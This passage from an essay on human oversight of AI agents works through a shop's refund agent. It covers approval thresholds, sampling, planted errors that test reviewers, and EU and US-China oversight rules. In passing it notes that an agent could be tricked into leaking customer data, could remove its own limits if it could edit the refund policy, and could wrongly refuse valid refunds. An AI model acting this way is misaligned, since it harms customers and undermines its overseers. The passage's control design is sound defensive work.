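The manager should also decide in advance what evidence would justify ending human approval. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all the practitioners described human approval as the current default, and many expected to relax it later. One, from the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. That is sensible if the confidence comes from checked results and not just from habit.

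### After the clerk leaves

Overrides should expire automatically because people may otherwise leave them on, as they did with the switches that disabled elevator interlocks in uptown New York. If the shop recalls a $90 heater, the manager may raise the $50 limit for the day and forget to lower it. Software can restore the limit at midnight. It shouldn't show the manager a prompt to extend the override, because people get used to clicking "yes".

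The shop also needs a stop control for the agent and a person whom staff and customers can reach. If a refund agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, it could pay again when it restarts. The stop control should finish or cancel the current payment and leave the remaining requests in a queue. The shop could also let the agent pay refunds only when someone is available to handle problems, much as the 1937 elevator code required staff on the premises if an automatic car had no outside telephone line.

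The sixth condition is that the shop records incidents, so that it can tell whether removing the clerk made things worse. Nobody can tell this about the removal of elevator operators. The shop should record every mistake, how it was found, and how many requests the agent handled. It also has to look for mistakes that nobody has reported.

The shop should restore human approval whenever the system changes, whether through a new model, a new tool, a lower reasoning setting or a move into another country. If a clerk checks the first 300 refunds after each change and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent, by the 3/n rule.

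This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the shop needs someone who still knows how to judge a refund. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people who rely on AI lose the skills they need to supervise it. They suggest having supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI. At the shop, a clerk could handle twenty requests a week unaided.

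### The refund agent, task by task

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a day, most of them for about $40. If it meets the seven conditions, these checks seem reasonable:

| Task | Check | What makes it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records | No routine review | The agent can open only the records of the customer who is asking |
| Drafting replies | Sampling afterwards | Unusual or sensitive replies still go to a person first |
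| Refunds up to $50 | Sampling afterwards | Caps per order, per customer and per day |
| Refunds above $50 | Approval beforehand | The reviewer has enough time and catches planted errors |
| Changing the refund policy | Approval beforehand | A person makes the change, and the agent has no access |

Reading a record doesn't change it, and a clerk who approved every lookup would soon stop paying attention. But someone could trick the agent into revealing another customer's details. Restricting the agent's access prevents most such leaks, and a log lets the shop investigate the rest. Automatic alerts can also help, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that they have to distinguish bad actions from unusual ones. For example, opening 300 records in an hour could indicate data theft or a product recall.

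A draft does no harm until someone sends it, but once the agent sends its own replies, the shop can review a random sample of 100 each week. If 1 per cent of replies contain a serious mistake, the chance of finding at least one is 63 per cent. The chance falls to about 10 per cent if only 0.1 per cent of replies do. Sampling therefore finds common mistakes more reliably than rare ones, so a person should review replies about injuries, legal threats or customers in distress before they are sent.

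For small refunds, the shop can compare the cost of asking a person with the cost of a mistake. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) works out when an agent should do this. If asking costs c and a wrong action costs w, the agent should act alone when its chance p of being right satisfies

p > 1 − c/w

If a clerk's time costs $1 a minute, a refund takes one minute to check and a wrong refund costs $40, the agent should act alone when it is more than 97.5 per cent likely to be right. For a $1,200 refund that takes five minutes to check, the threshold rises to 99.6 per cent.

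The formula assumes that the clerk is always right and that the agent's estimate of p is accurate. If the agent is 98 per cent sure but right only 90 per cent of the time, each refund it pays without the clerk costs an average of $4 in mistakes to save $1 of the clerk's time. Sampling lets the shop compare the agent's confidence with its results. The caps limit losses from fraud. If a fraudster finds wording that always works and shares it online, 10,000 people could claim $50 each overnight. A daily cap of $60,000, which is 1.5 times the usual total, would limit the loss to $60,000 instead of $500,000.

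The sample must also include the agent's refusals, because a clerk who approves payments never sees the customers whom the agent wrongly turned away, and those customers may give up without complaining.

Large refunds are hard to recover once the customer has spent the money, and there are few enough of them to check properly. If there are twenty a day, a clerk can spend five minutes on each and finish in under two hours. The clerk should see the order, the parcel's tracking record and the reason for the refund, as well as the agent's recommendation.

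The shop can test the clerk with planted errors, as long as the payment software blocks them even if the clerk approves them. If the clerk catches 36 out of 40, the clerk's true detection rate is probably between 76 and 97 per cent. A clerk who catches six out of 40 does about as badly as Anthropic's testers, and the shop should fix the review before relying on it.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit the refund policy. Typing 300 days instead of 30 would change the outcome of thousands of later requests. The policy also sets the $50 limit, so an agent that could edit the policy could remove its own restriction. The agent can still draft a proposed change and calculate what it would have cost last month. The manager who approves the change should not have a bonus that depends on paying fewer refunds.

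### Does a nominal reviewer give false comfort?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, is the best-known critic of relying on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't supervise algorithms as these policies expect. As a result, he argued, the policies create a false sense of security, help agencies justify flawed algorithms, and shift blame from officials and vendors to front-line staff. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an article he co-authored that criticizes presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as a cure.

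Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any human oversight they propose will work, rather than simply remove the reviewers. Other research supports his worry about comfort. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites a finding that including a person makes people more willing to use AI but may make the decisions less accurate.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws lessons from policing, takes the criticism further, arguing that when AI does a person's analytical work, proper review takes up the time the AI was supposed to save. This is a serious problem for a long intelligence report, because checking the conclusion may mean redoing the analysis. It matters less for refunds, because checking that a parcel came back takes much less time than corresponding with the customer.

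One reply to Green is that reviewers fail for particular reasons, some of which employers can fix. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, and suitable intentions. A clerk who can't see the tracking record lacks the information, and one whose pay depends on the number of approvals has an incentive to approve too much. Mitchell and colleagues accept much of the evidence against current review but want to redesign the reviewer's job, with breaks, batches of related actions and planted errors. These proposals are sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't present a trial that combines them.

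They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions partway through a long plan.

Others would keep human approval only for serious decisions. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) expects banks to let agents act alone when an action is reversible and the stakes are low, review intermediate cases afterwards, require approval above a threshold, and bar agents from some actions altogether. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would also require approval for decisions about vulnerable people. The main objection is that reviewers would see only the hardest cases and miss the routine ones that keep their judgement in practice. This is another reason for the clerk to handle some ordinary refunds.

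Delay also does harm, which is an argument for requiring fewer approvals. At a minute each, approving all 1,000 daily requests takes nearly 17 hours of clerks' time. If the clerks don't work on Sundays, a customer who needs the money for Monday's rent has to wait, even though the request was almost certainly valid. Honest customers who request large refunds also have to wait, so the shop should promise a decision within one working day and send late cases to a second clerk.

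Green's criticism applies to a clerk who approves 1,000 refunds a day and has never faced a planted error, but much less to one who has five minutes for each large refund and has recently caught most planted errors. A company can find out which kind of clerk it has by planting errors and recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests. If the approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company claims in its policy.

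Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to score well on them. A clerk who knows the shop tracks rejections can reject a few valid refunds to look careful. Planted errors are harder to game because the clerk has to find them.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union has the most detailed law on human oversight, but its main provision, Article 14 of the AI Act, does not apply yet. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some areas of education. The obligation was due to begin in August 2026 for most of these uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, partly because the technical standards were late.

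In June, the European Parliament presented the changes in a press release, *AI Act* (2026), as a simplification that kept the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticized them as mostly cosmetic and thought Brussels had only given itself more time.

The delay also exempts many older systems. If a company starts using a high-risk system before the new date, the obligations apply only if it later significantly changes the system's design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. Companies often replace their agents' models, so whether an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

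Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint Article 14 in full. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
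- stop the system in a safe state.

So the law requires more than a person's presence. It lists what the overseer must be able to do, but doesn't specify how many errors they must catch, how long they must have for each case or how many cases they may handle. Langer and colleagues worry that auditors could end up just working through a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has heard of automation bias. In a stricter alternative they describe, auditors observe whether overseers detect bad outputs and intervene correctly. That would cost more, and auditors might have to repeat it whenever the system or the staff changed.

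Article 14 does specify the number of reviewers in one case. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. But two careless reviewers are still a poor check. If each independently caught 14 per cent of errors, roughly the rate for Anthropic's testers, together they would catch about 26 per cent.

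The refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14 would not tell the shop which refunds a person must approve.

The American and Chinese statements of November 2026 concern military AI and are much vaguer. On 20 November, after talks in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the agreement more narrowly, as covering major strikes, and notes that neither government has explained how it will work.

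Xi called for keeping AI under human control at a White House summit in September and again in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global regulation at the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither leader's public position includes a test of whether human control works. If a person made the final decision on the Minab strike, as Amodei's statement suggests, the strike would have satisfied a rule requiring only human involvement.

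### Who gains and who bears the risk

The shop gains the most from removing the clerk's approvals, which cost $365,000 a year at $1 each. Most customers also gain, because they get their money sooner. Clerks may lose their jobs, as elevator operators did.

Customers whom the agent wrongly refuses bear much of the risk, and their losses will appear as savings in the shop's accounts. If the agent wrongly refuses 1 per cent of requests, at $40 each, the shop keeps about $146,000 a year that belongs to its customers. A manager who counts only the shop's losses will therefore conclude too early that the agent is safe. Customers need a person they can appeal to, and the shop should include their losses when it decides whether to keep the clerk.

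The remaining clerk faces a different risk, that of being blamed for the manager's decision. If the manager asks one clerk to approve 500 refunds a day and a large fraud gets through, the clerk's name will be on the approval. The manager should be responsible for the loss because he or she set that workload.
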